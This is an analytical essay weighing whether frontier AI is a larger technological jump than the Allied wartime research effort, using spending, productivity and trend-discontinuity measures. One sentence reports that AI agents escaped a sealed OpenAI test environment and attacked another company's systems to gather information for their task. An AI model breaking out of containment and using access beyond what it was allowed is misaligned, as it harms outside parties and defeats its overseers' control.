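# Is frontier AI a larger technological jump than the research effort of the Second World War?

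## The two episodes being compared

Between 1940 and 1945 the United States and Britain organised their scientists for war. Their work produced microwave radar, the proximity fuze, enough penicillin to treat whole armies, the atomic bomb and some of the first electronic computers. Eighty years later, a handful of mostly American companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on artificial intelligence. Politicians, executives and economists have begun to say that AI matches or exceeds what the wartime scientists did. Others think the comparison is wrong or even harmful.

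The two camps often argue about different things. People who invoke the war usually mean only the atomic bomb project, while people who invoke AI may mean a chatbot, a data centre or a share price.

### The wartime research effort

On 12 June 1940, two days before German troops entered Paris, the engineer Vannevar Bush brought President Roosevelt a short proposal. Bush ran the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a private research foundation, and he wanted civilian scientists to start work on weapons before the United States joined the war. Roosevelt agreed, and by the end of the month Bush was chairing a new National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), which consisted only of its eight members. This was unusual, as Gross and Sampat (2022) explain in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, because outside agriculture the federal government had paid for very little research beyond its own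 laboratories.

At its first meeting, on 2 July, the committee decided to pay universities and companies for research instead of doing the work itself. Within a year it had signed more than 200 contracts. But it concentrated on research and did too little of the engineering needed to turn a prototype into something a factory could build. It also had no medical programme, although disease had killed more American servicemen than wounds had in nearly every earlier war. So on 28 June 1941 Roosevelt created the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), with Bush at its head. OSRD absorbed the NDRC, added a Committee on Medical Research, drew its money from Congress and took on development as well as research.

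An idea for a weapons project could come from one of OSRD's own sections, from the Army or Navy, or from an Allied government. The section wrote a plan that named possible contractors, a cost and a duration. The committee voted on such plans every week, and Bush made the final decision, though urgent requests went straight to him. The review could take less than a week, and contractors nearly always began under a letter of intent, weeks or months before anyone signed a contract. The contract stated a problem in general terms, set a date for a final report, and left the method to the researchers. For medical research, laboratories instead sent in proposals, and committees of doctors and scientists graded them.

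OSRD paid for several approaches when nobody knew which would work. In May 1942 it had five rival methods for making the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. It had dropped one by the following spring and another soon after. Several companies refused the first contracts because these let the government decide who would own any invention. The NDRC gave way and offered contractors the first claim on patents, with a free licence for the government to use the invention in defence. The government kept the stronger terms for fission and for the large university laboratories.

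OSRD did very little basic science and mostly turned existing knowledge into devices. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of Bush's deputies, held that the time for basic research is before a crisis. One of OSRD's offices found manufacturers for trial batches, which ranged from a single radar set to thousands of rockets. Another sent scientists to the front, because soldiers who tested new equipment without expert help often misused it or misjudged whether it worked.

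The best-known programmes were these.

- **Radar.** Radar detects distant objects by sending out radio waves and picking up the echo. The Radiation Laboratory, which OSRD funded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made it work at microwave lengths, where the equipment is small enough for an aircraft and the picture is sharper. Crews could then find ships and planes through darkness and fog.
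- **The proximity fuze.** This was a tiny radio sensor in the nose of a shell, which set off the explosive when the shell came near its target. Anti-aircraft gunners no longer needed a direct hit or a lucky guess at the timing.
- **Penicillin.** Alexander Fleming had described its effect on bacteria in 1929, but nobody could make much of it. American firms produced about 40 million units a month in 1942 and nearly 650 billion in June 1945. At roughly a million units per patient, that is the difference between 40 patients a month and 650,000.
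- **Fission.** Researchers in Chicago ran the first controlled nuclear chain reaction on 2 December 1942. Their apparatus would have needed 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for a bomb. The Army took over the contracts in May 1943 and tested a bomb in July 1945.

British research contributed to all four. In the autumn of 1940 Sir Henry Tizard led a mission to the United States that brought blueprints, data and prototypes, including the cavity magnetron, a compact generator of powerful microwaves that physicists in Birmingham had built earlier that year. The magnetron became the basis of American microwave radar. The two countries also exchanged results on the fuze and on whether an atomic weapon was feasible. Howard Florey and Ernst Chain's laboratory at Oxford had purified penicillin, and Florey went to the United States in 1941 because he could not get British companies to produce it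 during the war.

The armed services also had their own laboratories. The Naval Research Laboratory and the Army Signal Corps had experimented with radar before OSRD existed, and the naval laboratory saw Bush's committee as a competitor. The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a separate civilian agency, continued its aircraft research. In computing, the two most famous machines came from outside OSRD. British codebreakers used Colossus from early 1944, and the US Army paid the University of Pennsylvania to build ENIAC, which was finished after the fighting ended. Counting only OSRD therefore understates the wartime effort, perhaps by a large amount.

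Much of what historians know about OSRD comes from Bush, Conant and others who took part, some of whom wanted the story to support their plans for science after the war. Gross and Sampat use these accounts and warn readers about them.

### Frontier AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date, where "general" means that the same model can draft a contract, write software and explain a chemistry problem. A model stops being a frontier model when something better appears, which lately has taken weeks or months. Researchers on AI governance often add to the definition that such models might be dangerous, as Hatz (2025) does in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Companies use the term more loosely for their best product, as OpenAI does in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

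The core of such a model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program feeds the model text, has it predict the next word fragment, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this across trillions of fragments. Later training rewards the model for useful answers and for correct solutions to mathematics or programming problems.

All of this takes calculation, and the amount is easy to estimate. Training needs about six arithmetic operations for every parameter and every fragment of text:

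compute ≈ 6 × parameters × fragments

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion fragments of text. Training required roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, which would take a computer doing a trillion operations a second about ten thousand years. Companies train such models in weeks or months by running thousands of specialised chips at once. Later frontier models have used far more compute.

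In 2020 researchers at OpenAI reported that a model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as its size, data and compute grow together. That gave companies some reason to expect that paying for a larger training run would produce a better model. But the curve flattens, so each further improvement of the same size needs a multiple of the previous compute. Since 2024 developers have also used the hardware to let a model work through a problem at length before it answers, which raises the cost of answering every hard question as well as the cost of training.

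Most histories of the present boom start in 2012, when three researchers at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network trained on two graphics cards. In 2017 a team at Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all later language models. GPT-3 followed in 2020 and showed that one model could attempt many tasks from a written instruction. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022 and the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. It released its first "reasoning" model, o1, which works at length before answering, late in 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model that anyone could download.

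By late 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were building the most advanced models. Chinese developers were about nine months behind, according to an American government estimate cited in *Qué tienen en común la IA y el proyecto Manhattan*, a September opinion column in La Nación. OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed the audience to the era of artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as a person), but this was the company's own description of its product.

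On 17 November, OpenAI released two successors to its September Astra model, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then led an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks, with 65 points to the new Astra's 62 and 60 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). Sol scored 57, the same as September's Astra, but cost $1.01 per task instead of $6.24. The price of a given score had therefore fallen by about five sixths in eleven weeks. The index measures performance on tests, however, and a model can gain points without becoming proportionally more useful in an office or a laboratory.

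In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) escaped from a sealed test environment at OpenAI and attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to get information for their assigned task (War on the Rocks, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, 2026). On 19 November, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time and raised $81.3 billion, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) called a record.

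A week after the share sale, *AI #196*, an issue of the commentator Zvi's newsletter, reported that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that has been open since 1859. If the proof holds, it is among the most important results in modern mathematics. But a newsletter is weak evidence for such a large claim, so the comparison with the 1940s should not rest on it yet.

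### The basic measures

Adding up the money spent is an obvious but unreliable way to judge which of these efforts was bigger.

Spending in the two episodes is hard to compare partly because the money buys different things. Research spending pays for finding out how to do something. It covers salaries, experiments and prototypes. Capital expenditure pays for lasting assets, such as buildings, power equipment and chips. The Radiation Laboratory's payroll was research spending. The American military's bulk purchases of radar sets, which came to more than $3 billion in the dollars of the day, were weapons production rather than research. The line is harder to draw in AI, because the same data centre can train experimental models and serve paying customers. The large totals in the news are mostly capital expenditure, and only part of that hardware is used for research.

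Because the two episodes are eighty years apart, their spending has to be adjusted before it can be compared. Correcting for inflation shows what the same goods would cost now. To show how heavily the effort weighed on the country that paid for it, economists divide the spending by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. American prices have risen roughly fifteenfold since 1945, while American GDP in current dollars has risen more than a hundredfold. A wartime project therefore looks several times larger as a share of GDP than it does when adjusted only for inflation.

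Both of these measure what went in. The usual economic measure of what comes out is total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined. Its growth is whatever part of economic growth remains after one subtracts the contribution of extra machines and extra work:

productivity growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth)

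Suppose output grows by 3 percent in a year, capital by 4 percent and hours worked by 1 percent, and capital earns a third of national income. Capital then accounts for about 1.3 percentage points of the growth and labour for 0.7, which leaves 1 point. Economists treat this remainder, called total factor productivity, as an imperfect measure of technical progress, because it also includes measurement errors and changes in how intensively firms use their factories. A boom in building data centres for AI can therefore raise GDP immediately without raising total factor productivity.

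The measure also misses some of the value of wartime research. A radar set that saves a convoy, or a drug that saves a soldier, may hardly affect it.

### Who makes the comparison, and who objects

The best-known version of the comparison is about money. Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, told a summit in Delhi in February 2026 that "20 times more is being spent by these companies than the entire Manhattan Project", the American programme that built the atomic bomb. NDTV's *20 Times More Spent On AI Than Entire Manhattan Project*, which reported the speech, put the project's cost at over $30 billion in today's money. La Nación made the same comparison, saying that the AI industry spends the equivalent of the Manhattan Project's cost every 19 days. The arithmetic is sound if inflation is the only adjustment. It compares one year of investment, mostly in data centres, with the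 full cost of a project that lasted several years.

Sunak also called AI the most transformational thing likely to happen in our lifetimes, and a general-purpose technology. A general-purpose technology is one that most sectors use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in those sectors. Steam and electricity are the standard examples. These claims about the technology could be true even if the spending turned out to be a waste.

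The American government has compared its own AI programme to the Manhattan Project. On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), an order that set up a federal effort to apply AI to scientific research. In it he called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Officials went further when speaking to the press and compared the two in scale, as McKenzie (2025) reported in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*. The order's wording is hard to refute because urgency and ambition are matters of intention. The comparison of scale is easier to check, and it has not held up so far. A year later the mission's director, Darío Gil, conceded that "we are limited by funding", as FedScoop reported in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

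Others used the phrase before Trump. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

The most prominent doubter of the comparison is the economic historian Adam Tooze, who wrote about it in the *Financial Times* in October 2026 and again in his newsletter. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, argues that the analogy is too comforting, because everyone knows that the nuclear arms race ended without a nuclear war, and that it hides how new the present situation is. He does not think AI is smaller than the bomb. For him, the main difference is who pays and why. The bomb was a state project, while AI runs on "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering". He cites a colleague's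 remark that closing down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market.

A few days earlier, War on the Rocks published the related objection that governments keep nuclear weapons under guard, while AI companies make money by spreading their product as widely and quickly as they can. Hatz reviewed 43 scholarly works that use nuclear history to think about AI, and found that critics also commonly object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses across the whole economy. Hatz still defends the analogy as a tool, arguing that people can learn from the ways a precedent doesn't fit.

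These objections are good, but they mostly concern ownership, control and danger, so a reader could accept all of them and still not know whether AI is the larger technological advance. Sunak's multiple of twenty doesn't help much either, because it compares budgets.

Almost everyone on both sides of the dispute also focuses on the atomic bomb, a mistake that Gross and Sampat have tried hardest to correct. Fission was one of dozens of OSRD programmes, which ranged from radar jamming and rockets to influenza vaccines and a new malaria drug. The Army took fission over from OSRD once the basic science was in place and the remaining work was largely engineering and production. *Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes the whole effort as "many moonshots pursued all at once". Comparing AI, with its many uses, to the bomb alone makes AI look much broader because it leaves out most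 of what the wartime scientists did.

The Manhattan Project is also an unusual basis for comparing spending. It cost about four times as much as everything OSRD spent, because most of its budget went to building and running enormous uranium and plutonium plants. In that one respect, it is more like today's AI companies, with their data centres, than OSRD is.

AI development is fairly compared with the wartime research effort, not the whole war economy. At the peak of the war the United States devoted around two fifths of its output to the military, and nearly all of that paid for soldiers, ships, aircraft and ammunition. Any technology programme would look small next to that sum, and we would learn nothing about technology from the comparison. Research and production can't always be fully separated, however. The scientific problem with penicillin was how to manufacture it, and the uranium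 plants were partly experiments. Similarly, a data centre might train new models at night and answer customers' questions by day. Any figure that mixes the two kinds of spending, on either side, needs to be labelled as such.

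## What counts as a technological jump

Spending is an input, so it doesn't show how large a technological jump was. If the Manhattan Project's uranium and plutonium plants had cost twice as much, the bomb would have been just as powerful, but judged by budget it would look like twice the achievement.

A technological jump is a change well beyond what the earlier trend would have produced. This definition needs a measure of change, and people who compare AI with the war have at least four different measures in mind.

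A technological jump usually means that a capability rises far above its trend. The best available device suddenly far outperforms its predecessors on some measure, as when a bomb releases thousands of times the energy of an older bomb of the same weight.

Economists more often mean a lasting rise in productivity growth. If a new technology lifts productivity growth from 1 percent to 1.5 percent a year, output after twenty years is about 10 percent higher than it would have been, and the gap is still widening. If the technology raises productivity only once, growth returns to 1 percent a year.

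A jump can also be a lasting change in the direction of research. Scientists and companies move into a field they would otherwise have left alone and stay after the original reason has gone. Gross and Sampat (2020), in *America, Jump-started*, conclude from patent records that OSRD permanently shifted American invention towards electronics and communications. Research as a whole need not get any faster, since physicists who go into radar are unavailable for other work.

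A jump can also be measured by power, since some inventions let a state or a company do things to others that it could not do before. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* counts nine atomic bombs built by the end of the American tests in the Pacific in 1946. Nine bombs could hardly affect national productivity, but they changed what the United States could threaten and what politicians would discuss. Hatz describes 1944 to 1951 as a time when governments seriously considered handing atomic technology to an international body, an idea that would normally have seemed naive.

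A technology can rank very high on one of these measures and very low on the others, so the claim that AI is "larger" than the wartime research effort has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies the measure.

### Measuring a step

Capability is the easiest of the four to measure, at least for a single invention. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, studied how often technologies leap ahead of their trend, as a clue to whether AI will. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) covers 38 trends, from the size of ships to the strength of chess programs, and measures each advance in years of progress at the earlier rate. This number of years is the size of the capability discontinuity.

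discontinuity in years = (size of the step ÷ earlier progress per year) − years since the previous record

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives a made-up example. Five years ago the record was 600 units, and it had been rising by 2 units a year. A new device reaches 800. The increase of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, but five years have passed, so the device is 95 years early. Without subtracting the elapsed time, a field that stagnated for a century and then caught up would appear to have jumped.

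AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is worth 10 to 100 years of progress on the earlier trend, and large if it is worth more. Its researchers called a discontinuity robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for a departure from it to mean much. They found ten events that were both large and robust on at least one measure. This count is weak evidence of how common such events are, because the researchers looked for trends that people had already suggested were abrupt. They also expect their data to contain many small errors.

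### The atomic bomb

The usual measure of an explosive is the energy it releases per kilogram, compared with TNT. In 1940 nobody had ever made an explosive twice as strong as TNT (Grace, 2015, *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*), but by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as strong.

According to Katja Grace (2015), the strength of the best explosive had doubled fewer than two times in the previous 1,100 years, or about once every 600 years. Then it doubled more than eleven times at once. Eleven doublings at the earlier rate would take about 6,600 years, and subtracting the few years since the last chemical record barely changes that figure. Grace's first estimate was about 6,000 years, and the later AI Impacts study puts it at about 7,000.

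That later figure is, if anything, slightly too low, because the researchers divided the bomb's energy by the weight of the whole device but counted only the filling for conventional explosives. They attribute the jump to physics. Chemical explosives release energy by rearranging the bonds between atoms, while fission releases it from the nucleus, where the forces are much stronger, and there was no intermediate stage between the two.

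The figure depends on how one counts. If one counts in equal steps instead of doublings, explosives had gained less than two units of strength in 1,100 years and then gained about 4,500, which would make the bomb more than two million years early. If one keeps the doublings but leaves out early gunpowder, the bomb is still over 3,000 years early. A historian can reasonably call the bomb a huge leap on any of these counts, but the exact number doesn't mean much.

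Measured by cost, though, the leap disappears. AI Impacts also estimated what each kind of explosive cost for the energy of one ton of TNT, in 2014 dollars:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Atomic bombs to 1946, cost of one more bomb | $16,800 |
| Atomic bombs to 1946, with the whole project's cost shared among them | $111,000 |
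| American nuclear weapons planned in 2013 | $400 |

The first atomic bombs were no cheaper than conventional explosives for the same explosive power, though AI Impacts warns that the evidence is weak. The prices for conventional explosives cover only the chemicals, and the cost of an additional atomic bomb comes from an anecdote in which an admiral asked the pilot of the Nagasaki mission what his bomb had cost, and the pilot answered about $25 million.

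The objection that someone chose cost per ton to hide the leap has some merit, because air forces don't buy explosions by the ton. American bombers had already burned much of Tokyo in a single night in March 1945, but they needed about 300 aircraft, and after August one was enough. Energy per kilogram is the natural measure for an air force, because weight limits what an aircraft can carry. A mining company that wants to move rock would naturally look at cost instead, and there the bomb offered no advantage.

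The size of a jump also depends on the assumed shape of the earlier trend. The steamship *Great Eastern*, of 1858, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of the trend that British warships had followed, a curve that bent upwards towards the vertical. Similarly, the length of task that an AI model can complete seems to jump with every new release when plotted in minutes, but looks much more like a steady climb on a logarithmic scale.

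A very narrow measure can show a large jump without a large technological advance. AI Impacts excluded measures contrived to show one, such as weekly seltzer deliveries to Grace's street after her household found a cheap shop. Single AI tests can come close to having the same problem, because a developer may train a model hard for one skill and raise its score from near zero to near perfect in a year or two.

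### Frontier AI by the same method

A fair measure for AI has to cover many skills at once. The broadest one with a usable history is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, which Epoch AI introduced as a composite of nearly 40 benchmarks. Few models have taken every test, and some tests are much harder than others, so nobody can simply average the scores. Epoch instead estimates how able each model is and how hard each test is at the same time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a sister index, which covers mathematics:

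chance of a correct answer = σ(a × (ability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has an even chance of answering correctly. Each further point of ability multiplies the odds of success on that question by the same factor, so the scale resembles measuring explosives in doublings. Epoch sets the scale arbitrarily by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, so a model at 143 is not 10 percent better than one at 130 in any useful sense.

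The most abrupt advance in the index came with OpenAI's first reasoning models. In the table Epoch AI published in September 2026, o1-mini scores 136.6 and o1, which followed three months later, scores 142.7. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that scores rose about 8 points a year before April 2024. At that pace, a gain of 6 points would take about nine months. It took three, so by the AI Impacts formula o1 arrived about six months early.

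Epoch's 90 percent ranges run from 133.0 to 138.0 for o1-mini and from 140.9 to 143.7 for o1, so the step between them could be as small as 3 points or as large as nearly 11. Since o1-mini was also a reasoning model, the step should arguably be measured from the best model before it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 130.0. On that measure, the score rose 12.7 points in six months, which puts o1 about 13 months ahead of the old rate. To count as even a moderate discontinuity, an advance would have to be ten years ahead, which at the old rate means a rise of 80 points. The entire rise from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was 36 points.

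The pace did change. Epoch AI finds that the best reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, against 6 for models without reasoning. (The previous estimate of the older pace was 8 because Epoch then split the models by date instead of by type.) When reasoning models appeared, their trend line was already nearly 5 points above the line for models without reasoning. By June 2026 it had reached 162, while the older line, if extended, would have reached about 144. Roughly a quarter of that 18-point lead came from the initial break and the rest from the steeper slope. The whole lead equals nearly three years of progress at the old pace.

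Epoch's report of April 2026 supports this reading, with some caveats. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted results that had not been used to fit it. On three of the measures, including the main index, a pair of straight lines predicted best, with a one-off jump for reasoning models and then progress two to three times as fast. But several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data don't clearly show whether progress jumped suddenly or sped up gradually.

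The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that this is because models get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained them for, though Epoch AI has only about a year of earlier results for comparison. The three measures that showed acceleration rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train models on millions of checked attempts. AI progress in legal advice or laboratory work may not have accelerated by the same amount.

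The comparison with the bomb is unfair to AI in one way. Explosives had hardly improved in eleven centuries, so almost any advance would equal many years of earlier progress, whereas AI was already improving fast in 2023, when the index begins. Epoch has extended the index back to December 2021 but warns that estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. But older records don't show a leap either. AI Impacts found no discontinuity of ten years or more in the strength of chess programs between 1984 and 2018, or in the image-recognition contest that the Toronto team won in 2012, although that contest had only two years of earlier results.

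The formula detects sudden breaks from a trend, so it can also miss a change of pace. The land speed record rose by 1.8 miles per hour each year before jet-propelled cars took it over and by 164 miles per hour each year afterward, but no single record was more than ten years ahead of the long-run average. A lasting change of pace can matter more than a break, and after enough years it puts a technology just as far beyond its old trend. The atomic bomb brought both a break and a faster pace, and by 1960 the best explosive was 5 million times as strong as TNT, about a thousand times better than in 1945. Frontier AI has so far shown a small break and a much faster pace.

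### Hard cases

The bomb transformed one measure of capability, explosive force, and the balance of power between states. It did almost nothing for most industries, because few businesses need explosions that large. Nuclear power stations came out of the same research, but they are a different product, so anyone judging the bomb as a jump in productivity should count them separately.

A leap in capability doesn't guarantee a shift in power either. Germany's V-2 rocket reached a height of 85 kilometres in 1942, which AI Impacts puts 120 years ahead of the trend in altitude, but Germany still lost the war. Long-range rockets upset the balance of power in the late 1950s, once the Soviet Union and the United States could put nuclear warheads on them. The height record of 1942 and the explosive record of 1945 would not have been enough to predict this shift, because it came from combining rockets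 with nuclear weapons.

Penicillin is hard to classify for a different reason. Fleming discovered it in 1928, long before the wartime effort got it mass-produced. That effort deserves nearly all the credit for penicillin if one counts patients treated, but none if one counts discoveries. Counting patients seems better, because so much wartime research consisted of making known science work at scale.

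Even then the size of the jump is hard to state. American penicillin output rose by about fourteen doublings during the war, more than the bomb achieved. But AI Impacts needs at least two earlier records to work out a trend, and penicillin had not been mass-produced before. So it looked at the drug's effects on syphilis, one of its main early uses. It found no discontinuity of more than ten years in American deaths from the disease or in the number of cases. Doctors already had an arsenic-based drug that worked, although it was slow and unpleasant. Penicillin's effect on infected wounds or pneumonia might look different, but AI Impacts did not measure those.

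A tool that everyone uses might add 1 percent to output. In an economy the size of America's, about $30 trillion a year, that would be a gain of $300 billion annually, or ten times the cost of the whole Manhattan Project in today's money. But if productivity normally grows by 1 percent a year, the tool would bring only one year of ordinary progress. Spread over a decade of adoption, it would add a tenth of a percentage point to annual growth, which statisticians would struggle to detect, and then growth would return to normal. Judged by its number of users, such a tool would look far bigger than the bomb, but it would not be a jump in productivity. Chatbots could turn out to be like this, even though they are popular.

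### What would have happened anyway

An earlier trend is only a stand-in for what historians call the counterfactual, which is how things would have gone without the war or without AI. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, and people with a stake in an invention have an incentive to imagine it as bleak.

According to a claim attributed to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), five years of wartime work advanced radar by 25 years. If so, radar in 1945 was 20 years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. That would be a fivefold increase in pace, spread over many devices, so it resembles the recent speed-up in AI progress more than it resembles the atomic bomb. But MIT housed the wartime Radiation Laboratory and still takes pride in it. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence laboratory that the university founded after the war, calls the contributions "stunning". MIT News credits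 the Radiation Laboratory with more than 100 radar systems and almost half of the radar deployed in the war. Historians can check those counts against contracts and deliveries, but checking the 25-year figure would require knowing how radar would have developed by 1965 without the war.

Radar was already being developed before the war. Invention & Technology's *The Road To Radar* begins the American story on 24 June 1930, when Lawrence Hyland of the Naval Research Laboratory was measuring a radio beam near an Army airfield and saw his meter swing unexpectedly because aircraft passing overhead were reflecting the signal. By the end of the decade, Britain, Germany and the United States all had working sets. The wartime contribution was therefore smaller than it first appears, but it is hard to say by how much, because much of the work in the 1930s was also funded out of fear of another war.

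The war probably brought the atomic bomb forward by more than it did radar. Physicists in several countries understood soon after the discovery of fission in December 1938 that a bomb might be possible, but it is difficult to imagine a government at peace paying for several enormous plants to test the idea.

It helps to measure a technological jump by how many years earlier it made a technology available. Suppose that without the war, companies would have learned to mass-produce penicillin in 1950 instead of 1944. The war should then get credit for six years of treatment, which saved a great many lives, but not for every dose since. The work that scientists would otherwise have done counts against that credit. OSRD took physicists and chemists away from other work, and there is no record of what they would have discovered.

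Economists try to get round the problem by finding a comparison group that the shock did not affect. Gross and Sampat compare American with foreign patents, in fields that OSRD funded heavily and in fields that it did not. This is probably the best evidence available, but the foreign countries were also at war, many of them on their own soil. The comparison is therefore much better for isolating the effect of the American research programme than for estimating what a peaceful 1940s would have produced.

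The size of AI's jump depends on whether the comparison is to a world without one company or without the whole field. If any one of the leading companies had not existed, a rival would probably have reached the same capabilities within months, since they follow one another so closely. Removing the whole field would make a far larger difference, but estimating it requires considering what its engineers would have worked on and what its hundreds of billions of dollars would have funded instead. A company that takes credit for everything AI can do is overstating its own contribution, as MIT may have done with radar.

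### Already larger, or going to be

Some people claim that AI is already a larger jump than the wartime research effort, and others that it will be, though the two claims often sound alike. Brockman's announcement that the era of artificial general intelligence had arrived was a claim about the present, which can be tested now. Sunak's remark that AI is the most transformational thing likely to happen in our lifetimes was a forecast. A steep trend can be good evidence for a forecast without showing that the jump has already happened, and the forecast could still come true even if AI is disappointing today.

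Atomic bombs, for example, were not a cheaper source of explosive energy than TNT in 1946, according to figures collected by AI Impacts. A rough estimate suggests that the weapons planned in 2013 would cost about 1/26 as much as TNT for the same explosive energy.

Forecasts about AI also differ in kind. Epoch's trend line for reasoning models, extended to 1 January 2027, reaches about 170, with a 90 percent range from 166 to 176. This extends only a few months past the data, yet the range spans nearly nine months of progress. The trend line forecasts test scores and implies nothing definite about productivity or power. Other people expect a sudden change that present trends would not reveal. Grace points out that when they compare AI to nuclear weapons, they are often thinking of the moment when a pile of uranium, long almost inert, becomes extremely reactive, rather than of the bomb's strength.

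The wartime effort has a large advantage in a comparison made today, because its consequences have had eighty years to appear, while ChatGPT has been public for four. The equivalent point for the wartime inventions is 1949, four years after the war ended, when only a handful of electronic computers existed and no nuclear power station supplied electricity to homes.

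## The size of each effort

The wartime research effort cost relatively little money but involved a very large number of people. Frontier AI probably involves more money and fewer people, although the figures for people are much less reliable than those for money.

### What the war's research cost

OSRD and its predecessor committee had $6.2 million to spend in fiscal year 1940–41, $39.6 million in 1941–42 and $142.5 million in 1942–43, a 23-fold increase in two years. By mid-1946 the total had passed $536 million, which Gross and Sampat convert to more than $9 billion in 2022 dollars. The medical committee had about a tenth as much as the committee for weapons and instruments. OSRD probably never cost as much as 0.1 percent of GDP in a single year.

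The Manhattan Project's planners first expected to spend about $148 million by 1944. By 1946 the project had cost $2.2 billion, about fifteen times as much, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. In February 1944 the leaders of Congress gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, later wrote that they still had no idea what the money was for.

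At its peak, the Manhattan Project took 0.4 percent of GDP and 1 percent of federal spending. The Congressional Research Service dates this peak to 1946, which looks like a mistake. The two percentages imply that federal spending was about 40 percent of GDP, which fits 1944 or 1945. By 1946 the government had demobilised and was spending only about a quarter of GDP.

Neither total includes what the Army and Navy spent in their own laboratories, which is the biggest gap in the wartime accounts. The Senate Subcommittee on War Mobilization's *Government's wartime research and development, 1940-44* (1945) surveyed the field but stopped before the last year of the war. A September 1947 statement at the Truman Library (1947) gives some idea of the scale, putting federal research spending over the previous year at $625 million, on work that ranged from guided missiles to soil erosion. That was more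 in one year of peace than OSRD had spent in the whole war, and it is hard to believe that the armed services started funding research only after the fighting ended.

If the armed services spent as much on research as OSRD and the Manhattan Project combined, the wartime research effort would have cost about $5.5 billion over five years or more, equal to 2.4 percent of American GDP in 1945. The assumption about the services' spending is a guess and may be too high.

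Patents offer an indirect check, because they include inventions funded by any part of the government. Gross and Sampat find that at the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents. That was more than five times the share before the war or in recent years, and nearly twice the share at the peak of the Cold War.

### How many scientists it took

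Gross and Sampat report that by October 1941, two months before the attack on Pearl Harbor, OSRD's projects had involved 78 percent of the country's leading physicists and 52 percent of its leading chemists. The percentages come from the directory *American Men of Science*. OSRD had only $39.6 million to spend that fiscal year, but it could involve most of the leading physicists because there weren't many physicists and their salaries were modest.

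"Involved" may include professors who gave OSRD one afternoon a week. But the effort kept growing after 1941, and Gross and Sampat estimate that it eventually engaged tens of thousands of scientists. OSRD itself had 1,500 staff at its peak, including 850 full-time paid employees, while the Radiation Laboratory alone employed more than 4,000 people. The Manhattan Project employed roughly 125,000, mostly builders and plant operators.

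AI has no equivalent directory. Headcounts from different companies are hard to compare because a job called "researcher" at one company may be called "software engineer" at another. AI companies have hired heavily from university computer science, but most physicists and chemists still work on physics and chemistry. The share of today's leading scientists, across all fields, who work on frontier AI is very probably much smaller than the share OSRD had drawn in before America entered the war.

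Comparing the two efforts in dollars leaves out how much of the country's scientific talent the war took up.

### What the AI companies spend

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta account for most AI spending. In *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), the technology analyst Charles Fitzgerald adds up the plans they report to investors. In January they planned capital expenditure of at least $640 billion for 2026. By the end of October the plan was $720 billion to $740 billion: $220 billion from Amazon, up to $205 billion from Google, $170 billion from Microsoft and up to $145 billion from Meta. The October total is nearly three times what they spent two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026).

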